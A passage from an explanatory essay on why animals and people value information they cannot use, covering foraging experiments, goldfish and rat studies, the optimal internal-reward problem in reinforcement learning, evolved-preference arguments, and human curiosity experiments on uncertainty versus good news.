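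That conclusion only counts against the idea that all information is worth the same. In the coin and juice task, people and monkeys gave up more for information when the possible rewards were further apart. A pigeon that dislikes uncertainty in the same way would also value information more when the wait could be 5 or 20 seconds than when it could be 10 or 15.

### Rats that left and still preferred more food

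Rats fit the foraging model less well than birds do. In *Paradoxical choice in rats*, Ojeda, Murphy and Kacelnik gave rats an informative and an uninformative option and varied how much less food the informative one provided. The rats preferred the informative option when it provided up to 20% less food, but switched to the uninformative one when the difference was 60%. If rats ignored the time after bad news, they should have kept choosing the informative option, as the starlings did.

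The most direct test is to give the animals back the chance to leave. González-Barriga and Orduña (2024), in *Rats’ performance in a suboptimal choice procedure implemented in a natural-foraging analogue*, built a maze in which six rats chose between two doors. Behind the informative door, the rat found open either a tunnel that always led to food (20% of the time) or one that never did (80%). Behind the other door, one of two tunnels also opened, but each led to food half the time. The rats went through the informative door on only 6% of their free choices.

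The researchers then added escape doors so that a rat could skip the tunnel and start again. The rats learned to use them almost immediately. They soon left on more than 84% of trials with bad news and never left on any others. But they did not choose the informative door more often than before.

González-Barriga and Orduña suggest that escaping may not have saved enough time or effort to make the informative door worthwhile, and the formulas above support this. The rats usually ran through a tunnel in less than two seconds, so escaping would make the informative door better only if they could begin the next tunnel within about 0.7 seconds. They took longer than that just to walk through a door when only one was open, so they were right to prefer the other door.

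This preserves the claim that leaving can be useful, but it conflicts with the model's second assumption. Rats that ignored the search time should have preferred the informative door, and these rats didn't. They seem to have taken the search time into account, while starlings and pigeons apparently ignore it.

The birds' preference has limits too. González-Barriga and Orduña cite *Temporal context effects on suboptimal choice* (McDevitt, Pisklak and colleagues, 2024) as showing that pigeons prefer the poorer option only when they reach its cue very soon after the options appear. Another study they cite found that the preference disappears when pigeons choose by pressing a pedal instead of pecking a key. A foraging rule about wasted time gives no reason for this difference, but the attraction of a lit key does, because pigeons readily peck at signals of food, much as some rats bite a lever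 that signals it.

### Whether the rule explains people

People seldom accept losses as large as the birds do. González-Barriga and Orduña describe a study in which 60 people who didn't gamble chose the poorer, informative option 26% of the time. *Human Choice Predicted by Obtained Reinforcers, Not by Reinforcement Predictors* describes another, in which students played a video game about attacking planets. They could choose a planetary system that showed them in advance how many enemy generals they would kill, but they would kill fewer there in the long run. Students who said they gambled chose it 56.5% of the time, and the others 23%.

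One could reply that people have the same rule as starlings but partly override it once they work out the odds. They would then still pay small amounts, as in the card experiment. This is hard to test, though, because a strong rule combined with a strong override could produce almost any level of spending.

The balloon game is harder to explain with the foraging argument, because players asked to see a balloon's limit after the round was over, when they had no chase left to abandon. They may have wanted the information to play better in the next round, but the foraging argument is about saving time on the current one. A rule about when to abandon a chase therefore explains at most part of human curiosity.

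The rule doesn't quite fit even pigeons, which show one of the strongest preferences, because they mostly eat seeds, which can't escape. Fortes and colleagues describe the choice more broadly, as one between staying and moving to other prey or another patch of ground. A pigeon can leave a bare patch, but ecologists would have to watch pigeons feeding in the wild to find out how often an early sign prompts them to leave.

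### What goldfish suggest about when the tendency evolved

The goldfish that showed no preference for information had a five-second wait and a 50% chance of food with either option. If search time is ignored, the foraging model predicts that the informative option should have seemed twice as good to them. The fish even did something like leaving when they swam away from the feeder after a bad-news cue, whereas they mostly stayed close to it after a good-news or uninformative cue. Yet when only one option was available, they were slower to enter the informative side than the uninformative side.

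Ajuwon and colleagues see this as evidence against conditioned reinforcement. Goldfish learn to value cues that come before food, so if this learning were enough to produce a preference for information, goldfish should have one. But in a later test, they chose the good-news cue over an uninformative one only 46% of the time, while the starlings strongly preferred it. If the fish found a certain meal no more attractive than a 50% chance of one, the good-news cue had no extra appeal to offset the bad news, and conditioned reinforcement wouldn't predict a preference for information.

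Ajuwon and colleagues also acknowledge that five seconds may have been too short and eight fish too few, although experiments of similar size found clear preferences in other species.

If the difference is real, the tendency may have evolved in the ancestors of birds and mammals after their lineage split from that of goldfish. The review *Dynamic salience as a basis for behavioural meta-malleability* suggests that this kind of information-seeking may depend on the pallium, a brain region that includes the mammalian cortex and is much less developed in fish like these. But birds and mammals could also have evolved the tendency separately, or goldfish could have lost it. Results from a single fish species can't show which of these happened.

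Another possible explanation is the way goldfish feed. Carp and their relatives, including goldfish, suck up food and scavenge, so they may have few long chases to abandon. If the foraging view is right, fish that hunt moving prey should have a stronger preference for early information than goldfish do, and experimenters could test this with the same equipment. Goldfish kept in tanks for generations may also differ from their wild ancestors.

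Ajuwon and colleagues suggest another possibility, which doesn't depend on chasing. Animals that look for information they can't use now may sometimes learn something that helps them with a new problem later, but searching takes time from feeding, uses energy and exposes them to predators. Evolution might make information rewarding in species that often face new problems, but not in species like goldfish, for which searching could do more harm than good.

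## The view that limited learners were given a reward for information

The remaining explanation is that information is itself rewarding. This is incomplete without a reason why animals would have evolved to find it rewarding to learn things they can't use. The proposed reason is that real animals can't always work out whether a piece of information will help, so a general liking for information may serve them better than trying to judge each case.

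### When judging costs more than it saves

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an animal often has the chance to find something out, for instance by climbing a rock to look around. It can use what it learns in 30% of cases, for a benefit of 1, and gets no benefit in the other 70%. The effort of climbing counts as a loss of 0.1. The animal could first judge whether the view will be useful, but the time and attention this takes count as a loss of another 0.1.

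An animal that always climbs gains 0.3 × 1 − 0.1 = 0.20 per opportunity. An animal that first judges, always correctly, whether climbing will help loses 0.1 by judging every time. It climbs only when climbing will help, so it gains 0.3 × (1 − 0.1) − 0.1 = 0.17, which is less than if it always climbed.

Judging first saves only the effort of useless climbs, which averages 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 per opportunity. It is the better strategy if judging takes less effort than that. It can also become better when climbing takes more effort. If a climb takes 0.2, always climbing yields 0.10 and judging first yields 0.14. So the argument justifies gathering information indiscriminately only when getting it takes little effort.

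In a laboratory where nothing it learns can help, the animal that always climbs for the view still climbs, and loses 0.1 each time. An experimenter who saw only those choices would call them mistakes, but always climbing is the better habit over the animal's natural life.

The animal could inherit a liking for information instead of the habit itself, and pick up the habit by ordinary learning. If it can't judge usefulness at all, the best strength for this liking is 0.3, the average benefit, because the animal will then seek information when it has to give up less than 0.3 to get it and skip it when it has to give up more. In the laboratory, it would give up as much as 0.3 for information it can't use.

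### The optimal reward problem

*Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) turned this kind of reasoning into a general problem. The paper separates two rewards that most work on reinforcement learning treats as one. The objective reward is what evolution or a designer in effect selects for, such as offspring or a score on a task. The internal reward is the signal the agent learns to maximise. The optimal reward problem is to find the internal reward that makes a given agent score best on the objective reward.

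The same researchers, with Jonathan Sorg, developed the idea a year later. In slightly simplified form, the formula of Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, is:

r* = argmaxᵣ Σₑ P(e) · E[F(h) | A, r, e]

A is the agent, including its memory and its way of learning. r is a possible internal reward, and e is an environment the agent might be born into, with probability P(e). The agent lives out a life h in that environment while learning to maximise r, and F(h) is that life's score on the objective reward, such as the number of offspring. The formula averages this score over all the lives and environments the agent might have, and argmax selects r*, the internal reward with the highest average.

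This view involves two searches, one inside the other. During its life, an agent learns how to behave in its environment. Over many lives, evolution or a designer selects an internal reward that works across environments. If food always comes in boxes but the boxes are in different places for different agents, the internal reward can favor boxes in general, while each agent has to learn where its own boxes are.

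The objective reward is one of the candidates for r, so by definition the best internal reward can never score lower than it. Another reward can score higher because the agent has to learn how to get what it is rewarded for, and the objective reward may give it little guidance. An agent rewarded only for having offspring may therefore have fewer of them than one that is also rewarded for something else. Similarly, if food lies at the end of a long series of steps, an agent rewarded only for eating has nothing to guide it until it happens to find its first meal, and by then much of its life may be over.

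The 2009 paper describes a simple case in which an agent lived in a small simulated world with food in one corner and water in another. Only eating raised its fitness, but it could not eat while thirsty. The researchers tried 3,240 internal rewards, and every one that beat the best purely food-based reward also penalised thirst. The size of the penalty mattered a lot, with fitness peaking at a penalty of 0.04. Some internal rewards made avoiding thirst so attractive that the agent neglected its food.

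### A reward for opening empty boxes

In that experiment, the agent needed water in order to eat. In their next one, Singh and colleagues looked for an internal reward that would be useful even at a time when nothing the agent did could raise its fitness. The agent lived on a grid of 36 squares, divided into four rooms, with boxes in two of the corners. When the agent opened a box, it stayed half-open for one step, then opened fully and let any food escape, so the agent had to eat during the half-open step. An open box had a 10% chance of closing at each step, and once closed, it held food again.

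In one version, the agent lived for 20,000 steps and the boxes were empty for the first 10,000. The researchers tried 54,000 internal rewards, each assigning a number to every combination of the agent's hunger and the state of the boxes. They simulated the agent's whole life with each reward and counted its meals. The table compares the reward that led to the most meals with the best reward that depended only on whether the agent had just eaten.

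| Situation | Best internal reward | Best purely food-based reward |
|---|---|---|
| Just eaten, both boxes open | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Just eaten, one box open | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Hungry, one box half-open | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, no box half-open | −0.05 | −0.01 |

With the best internal reward, a hungry agent lost 0.05 at most steps but only 0.01 when it had just opened a box, so opening a box was the least bad thing it could do at the time. (In a version with food from the start, opening a box earned a positive reward of 0.1 or 0.2.) The agent therefore kept opening empty boxes and learned where they were and how to get from one to the other. When the food appeared, it could start eating at once. It also ran back and forth to eat from both boxes, while the agent with the purely food-based reward mostly stayed near one box and waited for it to close.

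Someone who watched only the first half of this agent's life would see it opening empty boxes for no benefit, much as the monkeys seemed to work for no benefit. The search selected the agent's internal reward only because it counted meals over the whole life, and the boxes held food in the second half. If they had stayed empty throughout, opening them would have been a waste of time. Some other internal rewards led agents to open boxes even more often but eat less.

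Singh and colleagues describe the reward for opening boxes as emerging from the search. The search did set the reward's numerical values, but the idea came partly from the researchers, who decided that an internal reward could depend on the state of the boxes and not, for example, on the agent's location. The search could therefore find that opening boxes was worth rewarding, but it could not have produced a different kind of curiosity.

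A temporary reward might not have worked here. Programmers often add shaping rewards, which speed up learning without changing what the agent ends up doing. Their influence disappears as the agent learns. Singh and colleagues point out that such a reward would have had to last long enough to keep the agent opening boxes until they contained food.

*The Optimal Reward Problem* (Sorg, 2011) shows that the best reward also depends on how long the agent lives. In one experiment, an agent can eat worms or use them as bait to catch fish. The designer values a fish at 1 and a worm at 0.04, but fishing is hard to learn because the agent has to carry a worm across the grid without eating it. When the agent lived for between 12,000 and 25,000 steps, it had time to learn to fish but not to benefit from it. At those lifespans, the agent did best for its designer when its internal reward heavily penalized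 eating fish, the food the designer preferred. From 26,000 steps on, the best internal reward favored fish and punished eating worms.

### A penalty for predicting badly

Besides having a short life, an agent may be limited because it has too little memory, plans too few steps ahead or has an inaccurate model of the world. Singh and colleagues tested an agent that could not remember where it had already looked for worms. In 10,000 steps, it ate 1.1 worms when only eating was rewarded, 60.5 when it moved at random and 408.7 when it was rewarded both for eating and for doing things it had not done recently.

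In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) looked for internal rewards that could make up for several such limits. In their Dark Room experiment, the limit was a faulty model of the world. The agent moved around a small grid where food switched between two corners each time the agent ate. The shortest path between the corners led through a dark room of two squares. The agent could not tell these squares apart, so it treated them as one place.

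An agent rewarded only for eating never learned to cross the room. It kept going in and coming out on the same side because its model predicted that it would sometimes come out on the other side. It got 13.8 meals per 1,000 steps.

The researchers then let the internal reward depend on two more things. One was how wrong the agent's recent predictions had been in a given situation. The other was how rarely it had tried an action there. The best combination they found was:

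internal reward = 0.267 × food − 0.963 × model error + 0.047 × novelty

The penalty on model error kept the agent out of the dark room, so it took the long way round. The agent also got a small reward for novelty, because a new agent predicts badly everywhere and might otherwise never stay anywhere long enough to improve. With this reward, the agent got 0.0895 meals per step, more than six times as many as before. The best possible agent that avoids the dark room gets 0.0903.

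The exact weights hardly mattered. The researchers found a second set of weights for a different world, where a fan blew the agent away from its food. Each set also worked well in the other world, and so did a rounded version of the two (0.25, −1 and 0.05). This makes it more plausible that such a reward could evolve, since the weights wouldn't have to be exact. The thirst penalty, by contrast, helped only within a narrow range.

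The penalty in this experiment was for being wrong about the odds, and the researchers designed it to ignore ordinary chance. An agent that has learned that a coin is fair has almost no error by this measure, even though it can't predict any single toss. Similarly, a monkey that has learned that half its drinks are big would get almost no penalty for waiting without news. A dislike of uncertainty would explain why monkeys want informative cues, but this penalty could not have produced that preference.

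Sorg and colleagues seem to have anticipated the objection that they built worlds in which their rewards were bound to help, because their last experiment used a standard test problem in which an agent has to swing a two-jointed arm up above a line. An extra reward for the height of the arm's tip helped at every setting except the crudest. The experiments show that rewarding something other than the goal can help a limited learner. Whether rewarding information helps needs a separate argument, because none of these agents faced the monkeys' choice between a cue that reveals an outcome and one that doesn't.

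### Why an unbounded agent would gain nothing

If internal rewards make up for limits, they should become less useful as the limits disappear. Sorg and colleagues tested this with an agent that could see a worm at the end of one of three corridors but could plan only a fixed number of steps ahead. When the worm was further away than that, the agent rated all moves equally, so it wandered at random. An added reward for actions it had not taken recently made it search more systematically.

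The worm was never more than eight steps away, so an agent that planned eight or more steps ahead did as well with a reward only for eating as with any other reward. No reward could help an agent that didn't plan at all. The right internal reward helped most at planning depths in between, where it sometimes helped as much as two extra steps of planning.

Sorg and colleagues conjectured that this holds in general, and that an unbounded agent has nothing to gain from an internal reward that differs from the objective one. Sorg's dissertation treats the second claim as a consequence of the definitions. An unbounded agent turns past experience into action in the best possible way, so if it pursues the objective reward, no other reward can improve its behavior.

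An unbounded agent would not need a separate reward for information. This is close to true by definition, but it matters for the puzzle. Such an agent would still read reviews and check maps, because it is not all-knowing. But it would work out what each piece of information was worth for its later decisions and pay no more than that, so it would pay nothing for early news of a lottery result. On this view, an agent that pays for such news has some limit that the payment helps to make up for, at least in the environments that shaped it.

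A limited agent may gain nothing from a different reward, as the planner with a depth of zero shows. When a different reward does help, the right one depends on the limit. A reward for trying neglected actions helps an agent that can't plan far enough ahead, while a penalty on model error helps one with a bad model.

One example in Sorg's dissertation comes closer to a reward for information. Its agent tracks how uncertain it is about its environment but can't plan well enough to take this uncertainty into account. Sorg proves that this agent explores efficiently if it gets an extra reward in proportion to the variance of its beliefs. But the extra reward shrinks as the agent learns. A monkey that has done the same task for weeks has very little left to learn about the odds, so with this reward it should stop wanting the informative cues.

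### Why evolution would add a desire instead of knowledge

Economists reached a similar conclusion by starting from a different question. Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, ask why people enjoy food and sex when evolution selects only for successful descendants. They show that someone who fully understood how the world works would do best by caring only about descendants. People don't understand it that well, and evolution can't easily give them that understanding.

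Their explanation is that mutations can change what an animal likes much more easily than what it knows. If carrots are good for a species, individuals that like them a little more than others do will have more offspring and the liking will spread, however complicated the chemistry behind the benefit. For an animal to be born knowing about vitamin A and its effects on the body, its brain would have to change in a far more complex way.

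The animal can't easily learn such things for itself either. Samuelson and Swinkels mention the economist Arthur Robson's argument that descendants are too rare to learn from. By one estimate they cite, about 2% of random sexual encounters between people lead to a successful birth. Someone using trial and error to learn which foods improved those odds would run out of time, but could learn in a day where to find something sweet.

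Samuelson and Swinkels also work out how strong the added desire should be. In one of their examples, an individual can accept or reject an option, such as food that is risky to get. The individual knows its chance of success if it accepts, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If it rejects, its chance of success is always one in three, but it doesn't know this. Its impression of that chance is a random number between 0 and 1, so the impression is useless.

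If the individual cares only about success, it accepts whenever the known chance is higher than its impression of the chance of success from rejecting. It then succeeds half the time. When the two numbers are equal, it is undecided. In these cases the known chance averages one half, while rejecting actually offers only a third, so it should accept. A desire for the option itself would lead it to do so.

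Call the strength of this desire y, measured against a success worth 1. The individual is now undecided when its impression exceeds the known chance by y. In those cases the known chance averages (1 − y)/2. The best y makes this equal to one third, so that the individual is undecided only when accepting and rejecting really are equally good on average:

(1 − y)/2 = 1/3, so y = 1/3

With this desire, the individual succeeds about 52.5% of the time, compared with 55.6% if it had perfect knowledge. The desire recovers a bit less than half of the success lost to ignorance, without adding any knowledge.

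The same reasoning could apply to information. To work out what information is worth, an animal has to consider what it would do after each thing it might learn, including in situations it hasn't met. If animals tend to underestimate this value, a taste for information would correct the error. The taste should reflect only the part of the value that the animal misses, because it needs no extra incentive to seek information it already sees the use of. Samuelson and Swinkels make the equivalent point about courtship, which an animal need not enjoy for its own sake if it likes sex and knows that courtship leads to it.

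The taste for information should reflect the animal's error in close decisions rather than its average error, because a small added reward changes only close decisions. An animal could overestimate the value of information on average and still benefit from the taste if it underestimated that value whenever it was nearly undecided.

Evolution also can't fit a separate desire to every situation. Samuelson and Swinkels note that people enjoy few things compared with the number of situations they face. A taste for information could therefore be useful overall and still make a monkey give up water for information it can't use. They allow for exceptions where the senses provide a reliable sign. A steak on the table is harder to resist than the thought of hunting for one, they argue, because people's beliefs about hunting deserve more trust than their beliefs about whether they can safely skip a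 meal. If useless information had come with some reliable sign in the past, evolution could have weakened the taste for it in the same way.

### Informative cues as fuel for learning

Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka suggest that an animal might fail to appreciate how a cue that only tells it which drink is coming affects its learning. When they found that dopamine neurons respond to the promise of information, they asked whether this was a harmful "bug" in the brain's learning system or a useful "feature", and they argue that it is a feature. If Beierholm and Dayan are right that the preference for information comes from lapses of attention, it is closer to a bug.

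The argument starts from the fact that animals learn from predictions of reward as well as from reward itself. Suppose a monkey knows that a cross means a big drink. If it tries something new and a cross appears, it can learn straight away that the new action was a good one. Without an informative cue, it has to wait for the drink, and by then it may have done several other things that could also have caused it. The dopamine recordings show this difference in timing.

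Temporal-difference learning gets much of its speed from such predictions. Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka point out that the predictions depend on informative cues. An animal that lived where nothing announced a reward in advance would be able to learn from predictions but would have no cues to base them on. They therefore propose that any learner of this kind should look for informative cues, and that the brain may value information for the extra reward that better learning will bring later.

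They also point out that animals seem to predict rewards even when doing so doesn't help them. In many experiments, a cue comes before a reward and the animal only has to wait. It could ignore the cue, but many of its neurons still use it to predict the reward, even after long training. Sometimes predicting does harm, as when a monkey refuses to complete a trial because it expects only a small reward. This fits the idea that prediction has a value of its own, although it could also mean that the brain cannot switch prediction off.

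The standard models depend on informative cues but don't seek them. Many do try unfamiliar actions to learn about them, but they don't seek the cues that would help them learn the most from each attempt. These cues make the learner's estimates improve faster, but the model doesn't count this improvement as a reward. A programmer would have to add that reward, as the optimal reward problem allows.

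Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka report that TD(λ) models are averse to advance information. This is harder to explain, since by simple arithmetic such learners should be indifferent. The discrepancy probably arises because the arithmetic is based on a learner that keeps trying both options, whereas a learner that is free to choose will avoid an option after a run of bad luck.

In TD(λ), a prediction error corrects the estimate for the latest situation and, more weakly, those for earlier ones. The number λ, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the correction carried back one step. Suppose a learner has a learning rate of 0.1 and a λ of 0.5, and values both options at 0.5. If it chooses the informative option and gets bad news, the error of −0.5 comes right after the choice, and the option's estimate falls by 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, to 0.45. If it chooses the uninformative option and gets nothing, the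 same error comes one step later, so only half the correction reaches that option's estimate, which falls to 0.475.

The estimate for the informative option therefore swings twice as far in both directions. When it swings up, the learner chooses the option more often and soon corrects the estimate. When it swings down, the learner chooses the option less often, so the estimate stays too low for longer. Over time, this biases the learner against the informative option, because its estimate swings more. With a λ of 1, the swings are equal and this reason for avoiding information disappears. The bias should also be weaker in an experiment like the monkeys', where trials with only one target force the learner to keep trying both options.

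If this is right, a limited learner may need a reward for information because its method of learning steers it away from the cues that would help it learn. An internal reward could cancel that bias. But Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka present their argument as a hypothesis. To support it, someone would have to show that a learner with a reward for informative cues ends up with more food or water than one without, over a lifetime of both useful and useless cues.

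### How the brain could know what information is worth

Niv and Chan, in their commentary on the later habenula recordings, agree that the results challenge existing models of learning. They ask the reader to imagine a club that delivers a gourmet dinner every evening for a week, and to consider whether it would be worth paying more for a membership that included a 5 p.m. email with that evening's menu. The monkeys in effect chose the email, and they did so more consistently than monkeys typically choose a more likely reward over a less likely one.

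Niv and Chan find it hard to explain where the value of advance information about a reward comes from. A monkey can learn the value of a cue for water because water follows it, but advance information is followed only by the water that would have come anyway. They doubt that the brain values this information simply by how much uncertainty it removes, because people's choices also depend on how large the reward is and when it will arrive. The pleasure of looking forward to a reward would vary with both, but Niv and Chan think that this pleasure would be hard and perhaps impossible to learn from prediction errors like those that dopamine and habenula neurons signal. In theories of reinforcement learning, the brain calculates these errors from values that it also learns from them, so the theories do not account for a value that comes from somewhere else.

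A reward that evolution built in avoids this difficulty because the animal doesn't have to learn it, just as it doesn't have to learn that water is good when it is thirsty. Singh and colleagues argue that much of curiosity must be built in this way. Hungry rats will sometimes explore an unfamiliar place instead of eating, and will cross an electrified grid to explore. Monkeys will press a bar for a chance to look out of a window. Children start exploring so soon after birth that they have had little time to learn that it leads to food or comfort. Exploration also stays rewarding when nothing else follows it, whereas a cue that became rewarding through its link with food loses its appeal once the food stops.

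This is good evidence that animals have a built-in desire to explore, but a cue that signals a drink is different from a new place or a view from a window. The monkeys' good-news cue was always followed by a big drink, so they had no reason to lose interest in it, and conditioning could explain at least some of its appeal.

People and monkeys value information more when more is at stake, so evolution would have had to build in a rule for setting its value rather than fix it at a set amount of water. That rule could be a pleasure in looking forward to good things or a dislike of uncertainty. The limited-learner explanation of why the reward exists is therefore compatible with the savouring explanation of how an animal experiences it.

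## Is it uncertainty or good news that makes information valuable

Evolution could have made animals seek information by making uncertainty unpleasant, or by letting them enjoy good news in advance. If animals dislike uncertainty, they should give up more for information when there is more uncertainty to remove, and should want bad news as much as good. If they instead enjoy good news in advance, they should give up more when good news is likely, and should prefer not to hear about losses.

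### What each view predicts

An experimenter can change how likely a reward is, how widely the possible rewards vary, whether they are gains or losses, and how long the subject has to wait. The table shows how each change should affect what a subject will give up for early news. The last column gives the predictions of Iigaya and colleagues' theory, in which surprising news makes people look forward to a reward more.

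| Change | Dislike of uncertainty | Attraction to good news | Anticipation boosted by surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward becomes more likely | Rises up to 50%, then falls | Keeps rising | Rises, then falls, with a peak at or below 50% |
| Rewards vary more, same average | Rises | Rises, because the best news gets better | Rises |
| Gains become losses | Stays the same | Falls, perhaps below zero | Falls below zero |
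| Wait becomes longer | Rises | No clear prediction | Rises, then falls |

The most distinctive prediction of boosted anticipation is that people should pay to avoid early news about losses. Suppose someone will get either 50 or 70 cents, with equal odds. Both amounts are 10 cents from the expected 60, so early news of either one boosts anticipation equally. The extra pleasure is roughly proportional to this surprise times the average amount, or 10 × 60 = 600 in arbitrary units. If the amounts are 10 and 30 cents, the surprise is the same but there is less to look forward to, so the extra pleasure is 10 × 20 = 200. If the person will instead lose either 50 or 70 cents, early news adds 600 units of dread. Someone who simply dislikes uncertainty should value the news equally in all three cases, because the amounts are always 20 cents apart.

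Changing the probability of reward does not always distinguish a liking for good news from a dislike of uncertainty. Take the convex curve described earlier, on which a cue is worth the square of the reward it predicts. If a reward of 1 comes with probability p, the informative option is worth p × 1² = p and the uninformative option is worth p². The difference, p − p², is 0.09 when the reward has a 10% chance, 0.25 at 50%, 0.09 again at 90% and 0 at 100%. This difference equals the variance of the reward, a common measure of uncertainty, so a subject that cares only about good-news cues can look as if it dislikes uncertainty. Its interest in the informative option keeps rising with probability only if the alternative is no cue.

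### Evidence that good news matters

Some people pay to stay ignorant, which they would never do if they only disliked uncertainty. In a 2018 experiment by Caroline Charpentier, Ethan Bromberg-Martin and Tali Sharot, people became more interested in early news as a good outcome became more likely (Embrey, Liew and colleagues, 2020, *Do you want to know a secret?*). They paid to learn about good outcomes and to avoid learning about bad ones (van Lieshout, Traast and colleagues, 2021, *Curiosity or savouring?*). But they also showed extra interest when the outcome was most uncertain, for both gains and losses, so the experiment supports both motives: reducing uncertainty and getting good news.

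*The demand for and avoidance of information* reports five experiments with 2,361 people in all. In one, people were more inclined to get information when they expected it to be favourable. In others, people wanted information more when it seemed more important, even if they couldn't use it.

People sometimes avoid medical information even when they could use it. Huntington's disease is a fatal inherited brain disease. A child of an affected parent has a 50% chance of inheriting the faulty gene, and a genetic test can show whether they did. *Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing* (Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey, 2013) found that few people at risk took the test before they had symptoms. Untested people made decisions about matters such as retirement as if they did not have the disease. The result would have helped them plan, so they gave up instrumental value by avoiding it.

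Attraction to good news alone doesn't fully explain this, because people at higher risk were more likely to take the test. Oster and colleagues suggest that people at risk choose to believe they are healthy, and that the test would take this belief away. People who already have symptoms have less hope of being healthy, so they have less to lose by taking the test.

Good news can make information valuable even when it isn't about a person's own future. Marvin and Shohamy (2016), in *Curiosity and Reward*, gave 81 people trivia questions, such as which poisonous snake smells like fresh cucumbers. They had to wait 10 to 30 seconds to see an answer. Other people had rated how positive or negative each question seemed. Among questions that made people equally curious, the odds of waiting were 1.31 times as high for positive questions as for neutral ones.

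People were about as willing to wait for answers to negative questions as to neutral ones (a ratio of 1.02), although an attraction to good news should have made them less willing to wait for the negative ones. But the questions were mild (the most negative third averaged 3.4 on a scale from 1 to 7), so we can't infer how people treat news that would really upset them.

### Rats that heard only bad news

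Ajuwon and colleagues tried to separate the two motives by removing the good-news cue for some rats. Their 24 rats chose between two levers that each gave sugar pellets half the time, after 10 seconds. For one group, the informative lever produced one sound when food was coming and another when it wasn't. For a second group, it produced a sound only when food was coming, and for a third, only when no food was coming.

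All three groups came to prefer the informative lever. In the last three sessions, the rats that heard both sounds chose it 99.8% of the time, those that heard only good news 98.8%, and those that heard only bad news 90%. The rats that heard only bad news also took longer to develop the preference.

The 90% result could still reflect a desire for good news. The informative lever never produced a good-news sound, which seems to favor a dislike of uncertainty as the explanation, but silence after pressing it meant that food was certain. The rats seemed to understand this, because they spent more time with their heads in the food tray during the silence than during the bad-news sound. Animals generally find it harder to learn that food follows the absence of a signal than its presence, which could explain why this group learned more slowly.

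A dislike of uncertainty alone doesn't explain the slower learning, because the bad-news sound removes as much uncertainty as the good-news sound. Ajuwon and colleagues conclude that uncertainty probably plays some role alongside conditioned reinforcement, but they can't rule out that conditioned reinforcement produced the whole effect.

### Monkeys that uncovered hidden cues

In *Uncertainty modulates visual maps during noninstrumental information demand*, Li, Daddaoua and colleagues (2022) measured both motives in the same two monkeys. Each monkey first saw a picture that meant a 0, 50 or 100% chance of juice. It could then keep its eyes on a mask to uncover a second cue, which showed whether juice was coming. Looking did not affect whether the juice came.

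In an invented example, a monkey uncovers the cue on 20% of trials when juice is impossible, 70% when juice has a 50% chance, and 60% when juice is certain. The effect of good news is the difference between the certain and impossible cases, or 40 percentage points. If this effect grew in proportion to the chance of juice and nothing else mattered, the monkey would uncover the cue 40% of the time when the chance was 50%. It uncovers the cue 70% of the time instead, and the extra 30 points are the effect of uncertainty.

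Both monkeys showed effects of uncertainty and of good news. The effect of uncertainty was clear in every session. The effect of good news was clear in every session for one monkey but in only 37% of sessions for the other, which was more strongly affected by uncertainty.

When juice was certain, the second cue couldn't tell the monkeys anything new. They still uncovered it more often than when juice was impossible, so they partly just wanted to see a sign of juice. The extra looking at 50% is better evidence that they wanted to learn, but it isn't conclusive, because an attraction to good news that rises quickly at low probabilities and then levels off would also produce more looking at 50% than a straight line predicts. That attraction would not make a monkey look more at a 50% picture than at a 100% picture, which White and colleagues' monkeys did while waiting for an informative cue.

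Li and colleagues also recorded from 68 neurons in the lateral intraparietal area, a part of the brain that helps direct the eyes towards important objects. The neurons responded to both uncertainty and the chance of juice, but only their response to uncertainty was consistently related to how strongly uncertainty affected the monkeys' behaviour. This suggests that the two motives depend on partly different pathways.

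### Curiosity about losses

If boosted anticipation were the whole explanation, greater uncertainty would make people more curious about gains and less curious about losses. Van Lieshout and colleagues tested this with lotteries. Participants saw a vase of 20 red and blue marbles, with an amount of money assigned to each colour, and the computer drew one marble. Both colours meant a gain in some lotteries and a loss in others. Participants got or lost the money whether or not they saw the result.

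In three experiments with 100 people in total, participants rated their curiosity about the result from 1 to 4. In a fourth, 34 other people could see the result if they waited another three to six seconds, which they did on 45% of trials. People were more curious about gains than about losses. They were also more curious when the result was more uncertain, and this effect was about as strong for losses as for gains, so the two effects seemed to add together.

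This is evidence against boosted anticipation being the only motive, though the task gave people little to look forward to. They received the money as a single sum at the end and never saw results they had not asked to see. The experiment is therefore a better test of whether people like good news than of whether they enjoy a long wait for something good.

*Uncertainty increases curiosity, but decreases happiness* reports that people in a lottery task were less happy when the outcome was more uncertain, for both gains and losses. This fits a dislike of uncertainty. But uncertainty lowered their happiness by about the same amount even when they knew they would see the outcome. If they were unhappy because they wanted to know the outcome, knowing they would see it should have helped.

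### Waiting for chocolate or noise

In the first experiment by Embrey and colleagues, 40 students chose whether to find out a result immediately or after a wait of between 1 and 80 seconds. They won either about 100 points or nothing in one block of trials, and lost either about 100 points or nothing in the other. They chose to find out immediately 63% of the time, and neither the length of the wait nor whether the trial involved wins or losses had a clear effect. Students who wanted early news about wins also tended to want it about losses (correlation 0.74).

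The points were worth only ten Australian cents, so Embrey and colleagues next used outcomes that people experience directly. One group of 49 people, who had not eaten for two hours, got either a chocolate or nothing. Another group of 51 got either silence or ten seconds of microphone feedback, the second most unpleasant of 34 sounds in earlier research.

| Wait | Chose early news about chocolate | Chose early news about noise |
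|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 45% | 52% |
| 2 seconds | 43% | 51% |
| 40 seconds | 70% | 73% |
| 80 seconds | 72% | 74% |

People wanted early news about the noise at least as much as about the chocolate, and they wanted both kinds of news more when the wait was longer. A dislike of uncertainty would explain this pattern. An explanation based on anticipation predicts that people should avoid news about the noise. A few participants did avoid it more as the wait grew, but most did not. The same explanation predicts that interest should eventually fall as the wait grows. Interest showed no sign of falling at 80 seconds, although Embrey and colleagues acknowledge that a fall might appear only with waits of several minutes.

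Another possible explanation for the noise result is that people who know a loud noise is coming can brace for it. The later monkey experiments had a final cue that gave time to prepare under both options, but this experiment did not. The same problem affects older studies in which people wanted to know whether they would get an electric shock.

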